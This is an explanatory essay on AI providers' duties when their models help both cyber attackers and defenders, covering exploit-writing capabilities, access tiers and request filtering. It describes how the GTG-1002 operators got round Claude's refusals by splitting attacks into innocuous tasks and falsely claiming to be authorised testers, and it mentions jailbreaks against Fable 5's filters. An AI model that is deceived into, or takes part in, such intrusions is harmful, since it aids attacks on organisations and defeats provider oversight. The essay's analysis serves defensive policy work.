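# Duties of an AI provider whose model is used by both attackers and defenders

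## Why one model ends up serving attackers and defenders

A few companies, among them Anthropic, OpenAI and Google, build the most capable AI models, run them on computers they control and sell access over the internet. Each company is the provider of its model. Many of its customers work in computer security, where they look for weaknesses in software, test company networks and investigate break-ins. Criminals and government spies want help with much of the same work, and they can open accounts too. *AI and Cybersecurity* (2026), a report by the US Congress's audit office, GAO, describes both kinds of use. In June 2026 an attacker had several AI agents refine malicious software so that security products would miss it. Defenders use the same generation of models to find flaws in source code and to search network records for signs of intrusion.

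A vulnerability is a flaw in software that lets someone do what the system should forbid, such as reading another user's files. An exploit is working code, or a method, that takes advantage of a vulnerability. A zero-day is a vulnerability for which the software's maker has no fix yet, usually because the maker does not know about it. In a penetration test, someone attacks a system with its owner's permission to find weaknesses. A red team is a group authorised to act as an attacker against its own organisation or a client. Uplift is what a model adds to what a person could have done without it, so the same answer may give a novice a lot of uplift and an expert almost none.

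### The same work, with and without permission

To find a flaw in a program and prove that it is real, a tester reads the code, guesses where a check is missing, runs the program to test the guess, and writes a small exploit that triggers the flaw. The tester needs the exploit as proof because many suspected flaws turn out to be harmless.

In *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities*, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) gave this task to a model that Anthropic announced on 7 April 2026. They placed the model in a sealed-off workspace with a program and its source code, and asked it to look for a vulnerability. In a typical run, the model read the code, ran the program to confirm or reject its guesses, and finished either with no finding or with a bug report and a working demonstration. One run found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security.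 An outsider could have used it to crash OpenBSD machines remotely and repeatedly. OpenBSD has since fixed the flaw.

Seven months earlier, spies had put an earlier Claude model through nearly the same sequence against a live target. According to Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the model scanned the target's systems, identified a flaw, wrote an exploit, confirmed that it worked and produced a report for a human to review. The technical work was the same up to that point, but Anthropic's researchers then passed their findings to the people who could fix the software, while the spies approved a break-in. The researchers also worked on an isolated copy rather than a live target, but that difference does little to help a provider tell defenders from attackers, because penetration testers are hired to attack live networks. Their work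 is lawful because the network's owner has agreed to it, and that agreement need not appear in the code or the request. The provider therefore receives a dual-use request, one whose answer would help both a defender and an attacker.

A provider may be unable to build a model with only the defensive half of the skill. Carlini and colleagues report that Anthropic did not explicitly train Mythos Preview to write exploits. The ability came with general improvements in coding, reasoning and working without supervision, which also made the model better at repairing flaws. Exploit-writing is useful to defenders too, because a model that can demonstrate a flaw saves a human from having to check whether the flaw exists. The research organisation Epoch AI, in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), distinguishes finding flaws from exploiting them, and attributes the model's low rate of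 false alarms partly to its skill at exploiting them.

Withholding the skill altogether would also deprive defenders of its benefits. Staff at the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) spent two weeks using frontier models to hunt for configuration mistakes in a test version of their own research platform, and found and fixed several real ones. Epoch AI collected a claim from the security company Palo Alto Networks that frontier models did the equivalent of a year's penetration testing in under three weeks.

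### What the models could do by December 2026

Carlini and colleagues report that Mythos Preview found zero-days in every major operating system and every major web browser. Their Firefox experiment gives the clearest measure of the change. Anthropic's previous model, Opus 4.6, had turned known Firefox flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, they got 181 working exploits. They also report that Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and found a complete one in the morning. This evidence is anecdotal, but it concerns the people whom the model ought to help most.

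In an outside review, Epoch AI found stronger evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at writing exploits than that it was much better at finding flaws. The model scored roughly seven months ahead of the earlier trend on an index of about fifteen security benchmarks, most of which test exploit-writing. Serious vulnerabilities recorded by 21 notable organisations ran 262% above their 2025 baseline in May 2026, but Anthropic had just put up to $100 million of model usage into finding flaws through Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, and older models with the same budget might have found many of them. In curl, a heavily audited data-transfer tool, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms.

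Taking over a company's network requires far more than finding and exploiting a single flaw. It takes dozens of steps across many machines. AISI tests whether models can do this on a cyber range, a simulated network built for attack exercises. In *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, AISI reported that the model was the first to finish a 32-step simulated attack that would take a human expert an estimated 20 hours, succeeding in 3 of 10 attempts. The range had no active defenders, and setting off alarms carried no penalty, so AISI declined to say whether the model could attack a well-defended system.

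AISI then built a harder range, Zero Energy, with the security firm SpecterOps. The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), Britain's authority on computer security, reviewed the design. The network had strong security controls and no deliberately planted way in. On 1 December 2026, AISI announced in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) that two OpenAI models had compromised it in every run they completed. *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (Constantin, 2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in 12 of 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in 11 of 11, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. One run took 5 hours 18 minutes and cost about $50. The median for GPT-6.2 Astra was 15.4 hours and $168.

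*AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (Zorz, 2026) lists many caveats that AISI attached to the result. AISI had switched off the models' safeguards. Automated protection ran on the machines, but no human or AI team responded to alarms, and such a team might well have noticed something during a 15-hour attack. A misconfigured router also let the models reach protected internal services without first breaking into the outer machines, so the result is better evidence about the inside of a hardened network than about its perimeter. The testing company Irregular was more reserved about one of the two models, GPT-6 Astra. In *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, it reports that the model consistently found and exploited serious flaws but did not succeed against fully hardened targets.

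Real-world attacks have been slower to change. In late September 2026, *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reported that software makers were issuing fixes at record rates but that no comparable rise in attacks had appeared. Two months later, *UK cyber agency seeing 'marked rise' in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026) reported that the NCSC had seen "a marked rise" in AI-assisted attacks since September, though the agency said none of the weaknesses involved were new. By that account, attackers have so far gained mostly in speed, scale and cost.

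### The GTG-1002 campaign

GTG-1002 is Anthropic's label for a group that it judges, with high confidence, to be sponsored by the Chinese state. In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected the group trying to break into networks with Claude Code, a version of Anthropic's model that can run commands and operate software tools. The group targeted roughly 30 financial institutions, chemical manufacturers, government agencies and large technology companies in several countries. Anthropic confirmed "a handful" of successful intrusions but did not name the victims.

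Anthropic trains Claude to refuse harmful work, so the operators had to disguise theirs. They built a framework that split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and gave those jobs to separate instances of Claude. According to the full report, the operators also claimed to work for legitimate cybersecurity firms and said the work was defensive testing. In Anthropic's shorter post of the same title (2025), they instead told Claude that it was an employee of such a firm. In both versions, they lied about having permission, which Claude could not check from the technical work alone.

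Once a human had chosen a target, Claude did most of the remaining work. It mapped the network, found vulnerabilities, wrote and tested exploits, collected passwords, moved from machine to machine, and sorted stolen data by its intelligence value. In one sequence that Anthropic describes, Claude worked for one to four hours, and the human spent two to ten minutes reviewing the findings and approving the break-in. The tools were mostly ordinary open-source penetration testing programs.

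Anthropic puts Claude's share of the work at 80 to 90%. The full report applies that figure to "tactical" work, which excludes choosing targets and deciding to go ahead. The shorter post applies it to the whole campaign, with perhaps four to six critical human decisions per campaign. The narrower reading is safer. Anthropic inferred the share from the pace, volume and pattern of requests, and has not published a method that outsiders could check. A day after publishing the post, it also corrected the peak speed from thousands of requests per second to thousands of requests, often several per second.

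Claude made mistakes that slowed the operators down. It reported passwords that did not work and presented public information as secret discoveries, so people had to check its results.

The disguise worked long enough for the campaign to begin. According to Anthropic, the sustained activity eventually gave it away. Anthropic investigated for ten days, banning accounts as it identified them, and notified affected organisations and the authorities. Afterwards it improved the classifiers (automatic filters that score requests or answers) that it uses to catch security misuse. Its investigators relied heavily on Claude to analyse the data, so Anthropic's model served both the attackers and the people who stopped them.

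### Where a provider's duties come from

Whether Anthropic had to do any of this depends on the source of the duty. A legal duty binds a provider whether or not it agrees, but exists only where a legislature, court or regulator has acted. The statutes written for frontier AI are few and recent.

A provider voluntarily takes on duties through its contracts and published promises. Its terms of use tell customers what they may not do and let it close the accounts of those who do it anyway. These terms give the provider power over an attacker but do nothing for the attacker's victim, who is not a party to them. A public promise extends beyond the provider's customers, and although the provider can change it, it has to do so publicly. OpenAI, for example, has published the point at which it will call a model's security capabilities "Critical". One of two sufficient conditions is that the model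 can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets when given only a high-level goal. AISI could then compare its own results with that definition, and concluded that they supported OpenAI's rating of both Astra models. Carlini and colleagues made a different kind of promise, that Anthropic would announce in advance any change to its human review of bug reports.

The moral claim doesn't depend on a law or a contract. Anyone who can foresee a serious harm and prevent it without undue burden ought to do so. This duty covers the 30 or so targets of GTG-1002 whatever Anthropic's contracts said. It must also extend to harms a provider could discover with reasonable effort, because otherwise a provider could escape the duty by keeping no records, and the most careless company would be rewarded. But looking for these harms also burdens customers. Reading their requests intrudes on the honest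 majority, including penetration testers who owe their clients secrecy, and wrongly closing an account can leave a defender without a tool during an emergency. How much the moral claim demands therefore depends on how accurately a provider can tell attackers from other customers.

### The toolmaker's objection

Some people would deny that a provider is morally responsible for what attackers do with its model. They would say that a company that makes crowbars is not responsible for burglaries, because it cannot know what each buyer intends, most buyers are honest, and the burglar makes his own decision after the sale. Computer security has long worked on this basis. The GTG-1002 operators used open-source network scanners and password crackers, and hardly anyone would blame the programmers who wrote them.

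History gives the objection some support. Fuzzers are programs that feed software large amounts of random input to make it crash. Carlini and colleagues recall that when fuzzers first came into wide use, people feared they would help attackers. They did, but they are now also a standard part of defence, and a good deal of important software would be less secure if their makers had held them back.

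The comparison to a crowbar weakens when the maker also runs the tool. A model stays on the provider's computers, which carry out each of its steps in an attack as the attack happens. A closer comparison is a firm that sends locksmiths to whatever address a customer gives. Such a firm may fairly say that it was deceived the first time, but not that it had no control after the sale. Anthropic could notice a pattern across many requests and cut the operators off partway through, while the developer of a network scanner can do neither.

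Unlike a crowbar maker, who can only choose whether to sell the same crowbar, a provider can also give different customers different versions of its model. In August 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026), OpenAI's tests found that a version for approved defenders answered 95% of advanced security requests, compared with 1.5% for the standard GPT-5.6 Sol.

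This reply to the objection depends on the provider seeing what its customers do, and providers often see little of it. Anthropic could see GTG-1002's requests, but some intrusions succeeded before it stopped the campaign. It could not see anything the group did with other companies' models. Martin reported that the attackers behind the recent rise in Britain combine red-team software with "cheap, capable open models or illegal API resellers". A reseller's customers use the model through the reseller's account instead of their own. Anyone can download and run an open model, so its maker sees no requests and has no account to close, and much of the objection still applies. The maker's only chance to prevent misuse is when it decides whether to release the model.

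## Choosing how widely to release the model

A provider first has to decide who can use its model. It can publish the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so that anyone can download and run it. It can keep the weights private and sell access to the public, with safeguards that block some requests but allow exceptions for customers it trusts. Or it can give access only to a few chosen defenders.

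Open release is the only option a provider cannot reverse. A provider that starts with fifty customers can expand to fifty thousand a month later, but it cannot recall a model file that people have already copied. Those people can retrain the model to stop refusing requests, and they can also make it more capable. Researchers at Carnegie Mellon University and Anthropic, for instance, built scaffolding (software that organises a model's work and connects it to tools) that let existing models carry out complex attack sequences they had previously failed at. A provider considering open release therefore has to test what the model can do today and also guess what strangers will add to it.

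### Differential access

Differential access means controlling who gets a capability so that defenders gain more from it than attackers do. The researchers who developed the idea into a framework in 2025 objected that providers usually restricted a capability after considering how criminals might misuse it, without checking which defenders could have used it safely.

The framework has three approaches, and a provider moves towards the stricter ones as its model becomes more dangerous. Under Promote Access, which suits low-risk capabilities, the provider spreads the model as widely as it can, perhaps by publishing the weights or subsidising defenders who adopt it. Manage Access sorts users into tiers. In the framework's sample version, big software makers and security vendors get the model with minimal safeguards. Smaller security firms and independent researchers can ask it for an exploit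 that proves a flaw is real, but not for a detailed plan of attack on a particular target. Everyone else gets a version that withholds dual-use help.

Deny by Default is for a model that could give a small criminal group the abilities of a state, or make ordinary defences useless. The provider limits access to a handful of defenders, or in the extreme case to itself and governments. The researchers still want other defenders to benefit, for instance by receiving the model's findings without having access to the model.

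A provider chooses among these approaches in six steps:

1. Measure the model's security skills, and forecast what other developers could add to them.
2. Set a specific goal, such as reducing flaws in widely used open-source software.
3. Rate the defenders who could serve that goal, and select some.
4. Settle on one of the three approaches.
5. Plan the organisational side, including policies and help for defenders who adopt the model.
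6. Build the technical controls, such as identity checks, filters and monitoring.

For the first step, the framework uses a scale from AISI that runs from 0 (no skill) through 4 (expert) to 6 (a well-resourced state). A provider rates a model by its highest score in any area, so a model with a 2 in one area and a 5 in another counts as a 5. The researchers use skill as a stand-in for risk, which also depends on attackers' motives, their costs and the damage they could do. They admit that without better models of those threats, a provider will struggle to justify any particular level of restriction.

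For the third step, a provider rates each defender on maturity and criticality. Maturity covers how well an organisation protects itself and whether it has the staff to use the model. Criticality is how much depends on the organisation, either because its software is widely used or because it runs infrastructure such as a power grid. In the framework, "keystone defenders" are organisations that score high on both. A second group, which includes many energy and water companies, is critical but short of security staff. Both groups get access before skilled but less critical defenders, such as independent researchers.

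The framework also sets a minimum standard of security and staffing for anyone who receives advanced capabilities, and some of the utilities with high priority for access would presumably fail it. The provider could instead give access to the vendors that serve those utilities, as in the first of the framework's four example schemes.

| Scheme | Approach | Who gets access | What they get |
|---|---|---|---|
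| Accelerator for infrastructure security | Promote Access | Many start-ups and established security vendors | Early access and support for building defensive products |
| Dual-use authorisation | Manage Access | Many vetted security researchers | Help with exploits that filters block for other users, under closer monitoring |
| Rapid response force | Manage Access | A small group of keystone defenders | Joint work on new capabilities, to find and fix flaws before software ships |
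| Adversarial testing as a service | Deny by Default | Almost nobody directly | Simulated state-level attacks on defenders' systems, which the model's owner runs for them |

### Two choices in April 2026

On 7 April, Anthropic released Mythos Preview only to selected organisations. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) lists eleven outside launch partners. They were the software and cloud companies Microsoft, Google, Apple and Amazon Web Services, the hardware makers NVIDIA, Broadcom and Cisco, the security vendors Palo Alto Networks and CrowdStrike, the bank JPMorganChase, and the Linux Foundation, which supports open-source software. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered $100 million in usage credits, about $2 million per organisation if shared evenly, and donated another $4 million to open-source security groups. It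 did not plan to sell Mythos Preview to the public, but it hoped to sell models of the same class eventually, once it had safeguards that could block the most dangerous outputs. It planned to test those safeguards on a weaker model first.

The organizations Anthropic invited closely match the 2025 framework, whether or not Anthropic used it to choose them. The framework profiles Apple, Microsoft, Linux, Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike and Cisco as keystone defenders, and all six took part, counting the Linux Foundation for Linux.

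OpenAI took the opposite approach a week later. *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) said the company aimed to expand Trusted Access for Cyber, a programme it had launched in February, to thousands of verified individuals and hundreds of teams. Customers in the highest tiers could request GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of GPT-5.4 trained to refuse less security work, but OpenAI first released that model only to a limited set of vetted vendors, organisations and researchers.

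The two companies disagreed about whether a provider should choose which defenders get access. OpenAI wrote that it was not "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves", and preferred objective criteria and increasingly automated identity checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026), OpenAI researcher Fouad Matin told reporters that nobody should be "picking winners and losers" in cybersecurity.

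OpenAI and Anthropic also disagreed about safeguards. OpenAI considered its existing safeguards good enough for broad sale of its current models, and expected versions of them to be good enough for stronger future models. Seven weeks later, Anthropic wrote in *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) that neither it nor, to its knowledge, any other developer had safeguards robust enough for general sale of models with Mythos-level skills.

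Some of this contrast comes from differences between the models. OpenAI was loosening the rules on a model it already sold, while Mythos Preview was new and, by Epoch AI's index, well ahead of the earlier trend. OpenAI also kept its most permissive models for a smaller group. *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (OpenAI, 7 May 2026) describes GPT-5.5-Cyber as a limited preview for defenders of critical infrastructure, meant to be more permissive than the ordinary GPT-5.5 but not much more capable.

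Anthropic then moved towards OpenAI's arrangement. On 2 June it added about 150 organisations in more than 15 countries to Glasswing, including suppliers of power, water, healthcare and communications. It estimated that a major attack on most of its partners could affect more than 100 million people. Each new member first had to meet Anthropic's security requirements, a sensible condition because access to such a model makes an organisation a target for theft. According to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026), the total came to about 200, and Anthropic declined to name the new members. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic expands Project Glasswing cybersecurity program to 150 more organizations* (2026), citing the Financial Times, lists NATO and the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, among them.

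On 9 June, Anthropic released one new model under two names. Anyone could buy Fable 5, which uses classifiers to pass security requests to an older, weaker model. Glasswing members got Mythos 5, which doesn't have the security safeguards.

Anthropic widened access again over the following months. On 21 August, it let customers on its Enterprise plans scan their own code with Mythos 5 through a product called Claude Security. These customers receive a list of flaws and suggested fixes, and cannot give the model other instructions. This is close to the framework's idea of selling a service instead of the model, and it suits defenders who want their code checked and don't need to direct an attack. On 6 October, Anthropic opened its most capable models, including Mythos 5.1, to security professionals who qualify for one of three access tiers, and said that Glasswing members would move into one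 of them.

By 9 November 2026, when Anthropic published *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, it was routine for the company to release Fable to everybody and Mythos only to organisations that applied and qualified. The public version was also becoming less restrictive. Pogorelec (2026) reports in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* that Fable 5.2 blocked 55% fewer requests in early tests, and Anthropic says the new model's safeguards are as strong as the previous model's.

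By August, OpenAI also offered a much less restricted version of its model to approved defenders. Both providers now sell a restricted model to the public and a less restricted one to customers they have vetted, though they still differ over how many defenders to admit and how to choose them.

Google was a launch partner in Glasswing, and participants can buy access to Mythos Preview through Vertex AI, Google's cloud service for AI models. Google also has its own agent for finding vulnerabilities, Big Sleep. By early 2025, Google DeepMind's safety framework for its own models had defined a warning level, Cyber Uplift Level 1, for a system that could help well-resourced attackers carry out severe attacks. The differential access researchers suggest restricting access when a model reaches a threshold of this kind.

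### How long the head start lasts

*Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (Anthropic, 2026) explains most plainly why Anthropic restricted Mythos Preview. Glasswing gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before similar models went on general sale or reached attackers. This works only if the model is well ahead of anything attackers can get, and if people install the chosen defenders' fixes before that lead runs out. Those fixes must also be worth more than the ones the excluded defenders would have made with access in the same months.

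On 2 June, Anthropic said it expected many other AI companies to have Mythos-class models within 6 to 12 months, and warned that those companies could release them without safeguards against misuse. On that estimate, defenders would have a lead of 8 to 14 months from the announcement on 7 April, ending between December 2026 and June 2027.

The earliest date in Anthropic's forecast has only just arrived, and at least one rival has caught up. Two OpenAI models compromised AISI's Zero Energy network, a harder cyber range than the one Mythos Preview could finish only some of the time. But the forecast was about many companies, and OpenAI is only one and sells its models with safeguards. The forecast of rival capability therefore looks reasonable so far, but it is too early to judge the more frightening part, about release without safeguards.

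On 2 June, Anthropic wrote in that post that adequate safeguards did not exist. It did not forecast its own announcement a week later, on 9 June, that they were "now robust enough for a general release". The new safeguards may have been in final testing when the first post went up, but a reader cannot tell from the two posts what changed that week. In the second post, Anthropic also disclosed that AISI, in a brief test, had made progress towards a universal jailbreak, a method of getting past the safeguards on almost any request. A different jailbreak technique soon led the US government to impose export controls that took both models offline. Poireault (2026) reported in *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* that they were back by 1 July, with a new classifier that blocks that technique in over 99% of cases.

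After 9 June, defenders' head start depended much more on a filter. In April, an attacker would have had to get into one of about 50 organisations to use a Mythos-class model. From June, anyone could buy access to one and try to get past the filter. In Anthropic's own tests, Fable 5 made no progress on the offensive tasks. This suggests the filter is strong against people who don't try to evade it, but the head start is meant to hold off attackers who would try.

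The other half of the argument is about fixing flaws. By June, Glasswing partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws, but Anthropic said the bottleneck had moved to verifying, reporting and repairing them. Even a quick repair can take weeks or months to reach users, and some machines go unpatched for years, so eight months is less time than it sounds. The attacks that Britain's NCSC reported in the autumn used no new weaknesses, so a lead in finding unknown flaws would have done little to stop them.

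It is also hard to say how many of the fixes came from keeping the model exclusive, because in April Anthropic both withheld Mythos Preview from the public and paid for a very large search. Epoch AI says older models with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. If that is right, a provider could get a good part of the benefit by subsidising defenders, whether or not it restricts everyone else's access.

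How long a restriction remains useful depends largely on other companies. If a rival keeps a powerful model behind its own filters, defenders retain some of their lead. An open-weight model of the same strength would end that lead, because nobody can filter or monitor what people run on their own machines. The differential access researchers suggest involving the companies that host open models for paying customers, which would help with attackers who rent computing power but not with those who own it. In 2025, the researchers already described open-weight models such as DeepSeek's as sometimes highly competitive with closed ones.

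### Who loses when a provider chooses

Restricting release leaves out most of the people who need protecting. Anthropic estimated in June that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers would need the most advanced tools. About 200 groups had access at that point, or roughly 0.1 percent of that number at most. They were also concentrated in rich countries. Glenbrook's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* reports a partial list of 14 countries that the Financial Times got from an unnamed source. All are wealthy except India, and none is in Africa, Latin America or Southeast Asia.

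Anthropic's best reply is that repairs also benefit people who have no access to the model. When Apple or Microsoft fixes a flaw, a clinic anywhere in the world can benefit by installing the update. This is a good reason to give access first to the makers of widely used software. But it does not help with a utility's home-made billing system, a badly configured firewall or a computer that nobody updates, all of which tend to be common in poorly funded organisations.

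In August, Anthropic partly filled the gap by setting aside $35 million in credits for securing open-source software and starting to build Mythos 5 into products that hospitals and utilities already use. But the Claude Security scans were for Enterprise customers, which leaves out many small organisations. Price is also a barrier, though it is falling. Output from Mythos Preview cost $125 per million tokens (fragments of text) once the credits ran out, while output from Mythos 5.2 costs $40. OpenAI's programme is more accessible, because an individual researcher without a powerful employer can apply.

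Another complaint is that selective access gives AI providers too much power over the cybersecurity industry. According to Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026), organisations spent two months lobbying Anthropic for access to Mythos Preview, and security vendors rushed to get frontier models into their products. Cisco, CrowdStrike and Palo Alto Networks were among the companies that had Mythos Preview from the start. A small competitor without it could fall behind for reasons unrelated to the quality of its work. Axios also points out that selective access lets Anthropic and OpenAI earn money from models they consider dangerous while they consider going public.

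The commercial motive doesn't show that the restriction was wrong. Anthropic presumably gave up sales by keeping Mythos Preview off the market, and defensive reasons alone would justify giving early access to a security vendor with thousands of clients. But a provider could choose many of the same companies for either defensive or commercial reasons, so outsiders need to see how it chose. Keeping the names of 150 organisations private makes that harder, even if some of them had good reason not to identify themselves as targets. The differential access researchers advise providers to be open about how they grant access, and warn that favouring some defenders could raise competition and antitrust problems. Anthropic suggested in April that an independent body might eventually be best placed to run projects like Glasswing. Such a body would still have to choose who gets access, but it could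 take that choice away from a company that profits from it.

Finally, critics can say that attackers will use something else. Some already do: the NCSC's account of the recent attacks in Britain mentions cheap open models and illegal resellers. But the alternatives can be much less capable. In Anthropic's Firefox experiment, Mythos Preview wrote far more working exploits than the company's previous model, so an attacker limited to the older model in April would have been at a considerable disadvantage.

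A restriction denies attackers only the capabilities that the provider's model has beyond the best one they can get elsewhere. That gap was wide in April, which is the strongest point in favour of Anthropic's decision. It narrows whenever a comparable model becomes available, while the harm to excluded defenders continues. The differential access framework accounts for this, since it tends to favour promoting access once open-weight models match the provider's own. A provider that restricts a model therefore needs to keep testing it against the strongest open-weight alternatives and relax the restriction when they catch up.

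## Deciding which requests to allow, restrict or refuse

The provider of a publicly sold model has to handle requests from people it knows nothing about, and a new customer's first message may contain only some code and a question about it. Anthropic and OpenAI both sort security requests into roughly three groups. Their models do ordinary security work for anyone. They decline dual-use work by default, but the companies relax this rule for verified customers. They decline the most harmful work for everyone.

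### The three categories

In July 2026, Anthropic's *Real-time cyber safeguards on Claude Opus and Sonnet* defined the two kinds of work that the company's filters blocked. "Prohibited use" covered work that is almost always malicious, such as writing ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. "High-risk dual use" covered work with real defensive uses, such as exploiting vulnerabilities or building attack tools. Anthropic would lift the block on high-risk dual use, but not on prohibited use, for customers who passed its checks.

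The same month, Anthropic published a longer list for its public model, Fable 5, which splits dual-use work in two.

| Category | Examples | What Fable 5's filters did in July 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | Debugging, fixing known flaws, configuring firewalls, analysing logs, responding to break-ins, studying malware | Allowed it, apart from mistakes |
| Low-risk dual use | Scanning publicly reachable systems, finding flaws that other tools can already find | Allowed much of it and blocked a large fraction |
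| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing, writing exploits, finding flaws that other widely available models cannot | Blocked it |
| Prohibited | Writing malware, evading security software, stealing data, sabotaging power or water systems | Blocked it |

Anthropic acknowledged that defenders regularly practise some of the activities in the bottom row, including evading security software and smuggling out data. A red team may need to do both to find out whether a client's alarms work. Anthropic prohibited this work because attackers gain far more from it than defenders do.

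That judgement can change as a provider gets better at checking its customers. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program*, as revised on 6 October 2026, has a shorter list of activities prohibited at every level of access. The list includes mass destruction of data or devices, denial-of-service attacks (which overwhelm a system until it stops working), physical damage, extortion, election interference and any request with stated malicious intent. These are only examples, so other bans may remain. But approved red teams can now get help with building offensive tools and imitating real attackers, which suggests that some of the work prohibited in July is now allowed for certain customers.

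Anthropic has also changed its rule on finding flaws. In July, Fable 5 was supposed to find a flaw if other widely available models could find it too, and refuse otherwise. This rule makes sense as a measure of uplift but is awkward to enforce, because the filter has to estimate how hard a flaw is to find before anyone has found it. Researchers at Amazon, for example, used the technique that led to June's export controls to get Fable 5 to identify several vulnerabilities that its filters should have kept it from looking for. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), weaker models could find the same ones.

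In September, Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* announced a simpler rule. Anyone could use the new model to find vulnerabilities, but not to develop exploits for them. The permission covers source code, the form in which programmers write software. The filters pass requests to search compiled programs for flaws to a weaker model, as they do with penetration testing and exploit-writing. Anthropic doesn't explain the distinction, but a company usually has the source code of its own products, while an outsider often has only the compiled version. The rule may therefore favour defenders without checking users' identities. It favours them less when the software is open-source, because attackers can read the code too.

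### Rating a request by its content

Lists of topics are easy to publish, but they leave many requests near a boundary. In *A Content-Based Framework for Cybersecurity Refusal Decisions in Large Language Models*, Linder, Segal and colleagues (2026) proposed rating each request on five dimensions instead. The work came largely from Irregular, the company that later tested GPT-6 Astra, with some funding from AISI. Security experts wrote and rated sample requests, then looked for pairs with the same ratings that seemed to deserve different answers. Whenever they found one, they refined the scales.

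| Dimension | What the rater estimates | Scale, from lowest to highest |
|---|---|---|
| Offensive action contribution | How much of an attack the model would carry out | None or almost none; minimal; meaningful; full or near-full automation |
| Offensive risk | How much harm the attack could do | Negligible or none; low; medium; high; critical to catastrophic |
| Technical complexity | How much security expertise the answer would show | Non-expert; apprentice (about 1–3 years' experience); practitioner (3–10 years); expert (10 years or more) |
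| Defensive benefit | How much the answer could improve security | Negligible; moderate; significant; essential |
| Expected frequency for legitimate users | How often defenders ask for this | Extremely rare or never; quite uncommon; occasional; quite common; extremely common |

The first three dimensions estimate what an attacker would gain from a single answer. Contribution and complexity indicate how much the answer raises the attacker's chance of success, since help with an easy task adds little to what a web search would provide. Risk measures the damage if the attack works. Linder and colleagues estimate the value to defenders across everyone who might ask, so a modest benefit to each adds up if the request is common. Complexity also affects this value, because a model that does expert work for an unskilled attacker can also do it for an understaffed defender.

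Under the framework, each provider writes its own rule for which requests to allow, based on the five ratings, and the paper gives three examples. The strictest allows only requests with low risk and at least moderate defensive benefit. A provider using it would refuse to review a company's internet address settings and suggest safer ones, because the experts rated that request as medium risk, but the two looser rules would allow it. Linder and colleagues say their strictest rule is certain to block too much.

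The ratings can also distinguish between requests that look alike. In one pair, the user asks how to make a program start automatically, first on Windows and then on a Cisco network device. Standard catalogues of attack techniques put both requests in the same class. The experts rated the Windows request as low risk, simple and quite common among legitimate users. They rated the Cisco request as medium risk, expert-level and quite uncommon, partly because such devices are worse at detecting intruders.

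In another example, a request to scan a company's private code grows by one instruction at a time. The experts' ratings for contribution rise with each addition, and the providers' rules give different answers along the way:

1. **Look for syntax errors and unused parts of the code.** This contributes nothing to an attack, and a provider can allow it for anyone.
2. **Look for common security flaws.** The contribution is minimal, because an attacker would still have to work out how to use whatever the model found. Fable 5's filters might have blocked this in July, but Fable 5.1 has allowed it for everyone since September.
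3. **Write an exploit for each flaw.** The contribution is now meaningful, since the model does the main technical work. Both providers treat this as dual-use work and reserve it for verified customers.
4. **Find vulnerable machines on the internet and run the exploit against them.** This is full or near-full automation of an attack on strangers, and a provider should refuse it for everyone. Nobody could have permission to attack whatever machines a search happens to turn up.

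The second and third versions differ in the technical work requested, so a filter can detect the difference. The fourth is also easy to recognise, because it leaves the choice of victims to the model. A request to run the exploit against one named machine would be much harder to judge, because the machine's owner might have hired the user to test it.

Linder and colleagues did not build a filter that applies their scales, so their examples show that the ratings can separate requests but not that a provider using them would make fewer mistakes. The experts sometimes disagreed, for example over whether one task needed an apprentice or a practitioner. Their estimates of how often defenders make a request also depended on where they had worked. The paper recommends taking those estimates from data, which a provider is well placed to do because it has records of real requests.

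A provider also has to sort requests automatically and quickly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a system with two main stages. A fast classifier picks out messages about cybersecurity, then a second, slower model compares the response with OpenAI's list of threats and blocks it if the risk is too high. Other classifiers monitor the model's internal activity as it writes and can pause the answer while a separate check determines whether it is harmful.

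### Whether to believe what the user says

Linder and colleagues told their experts to ignore what a user claims to be doing. Their best evidence for this comes from two requests to collect files likely to contain passwords from an organisation's cloud storage, then delete the logs that would show it. Three frontier models refused the request that opened with an explicitly malicious statement but complied with the other, which opened differently.

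The refusal was reasonable, but the same models would do the work for any thief who left out the confession. The experts thought the actions themselves would carry out core steps of a theft and that legitimate users would rarely need them, so it would have been reasonable for a content filter to block both versions.

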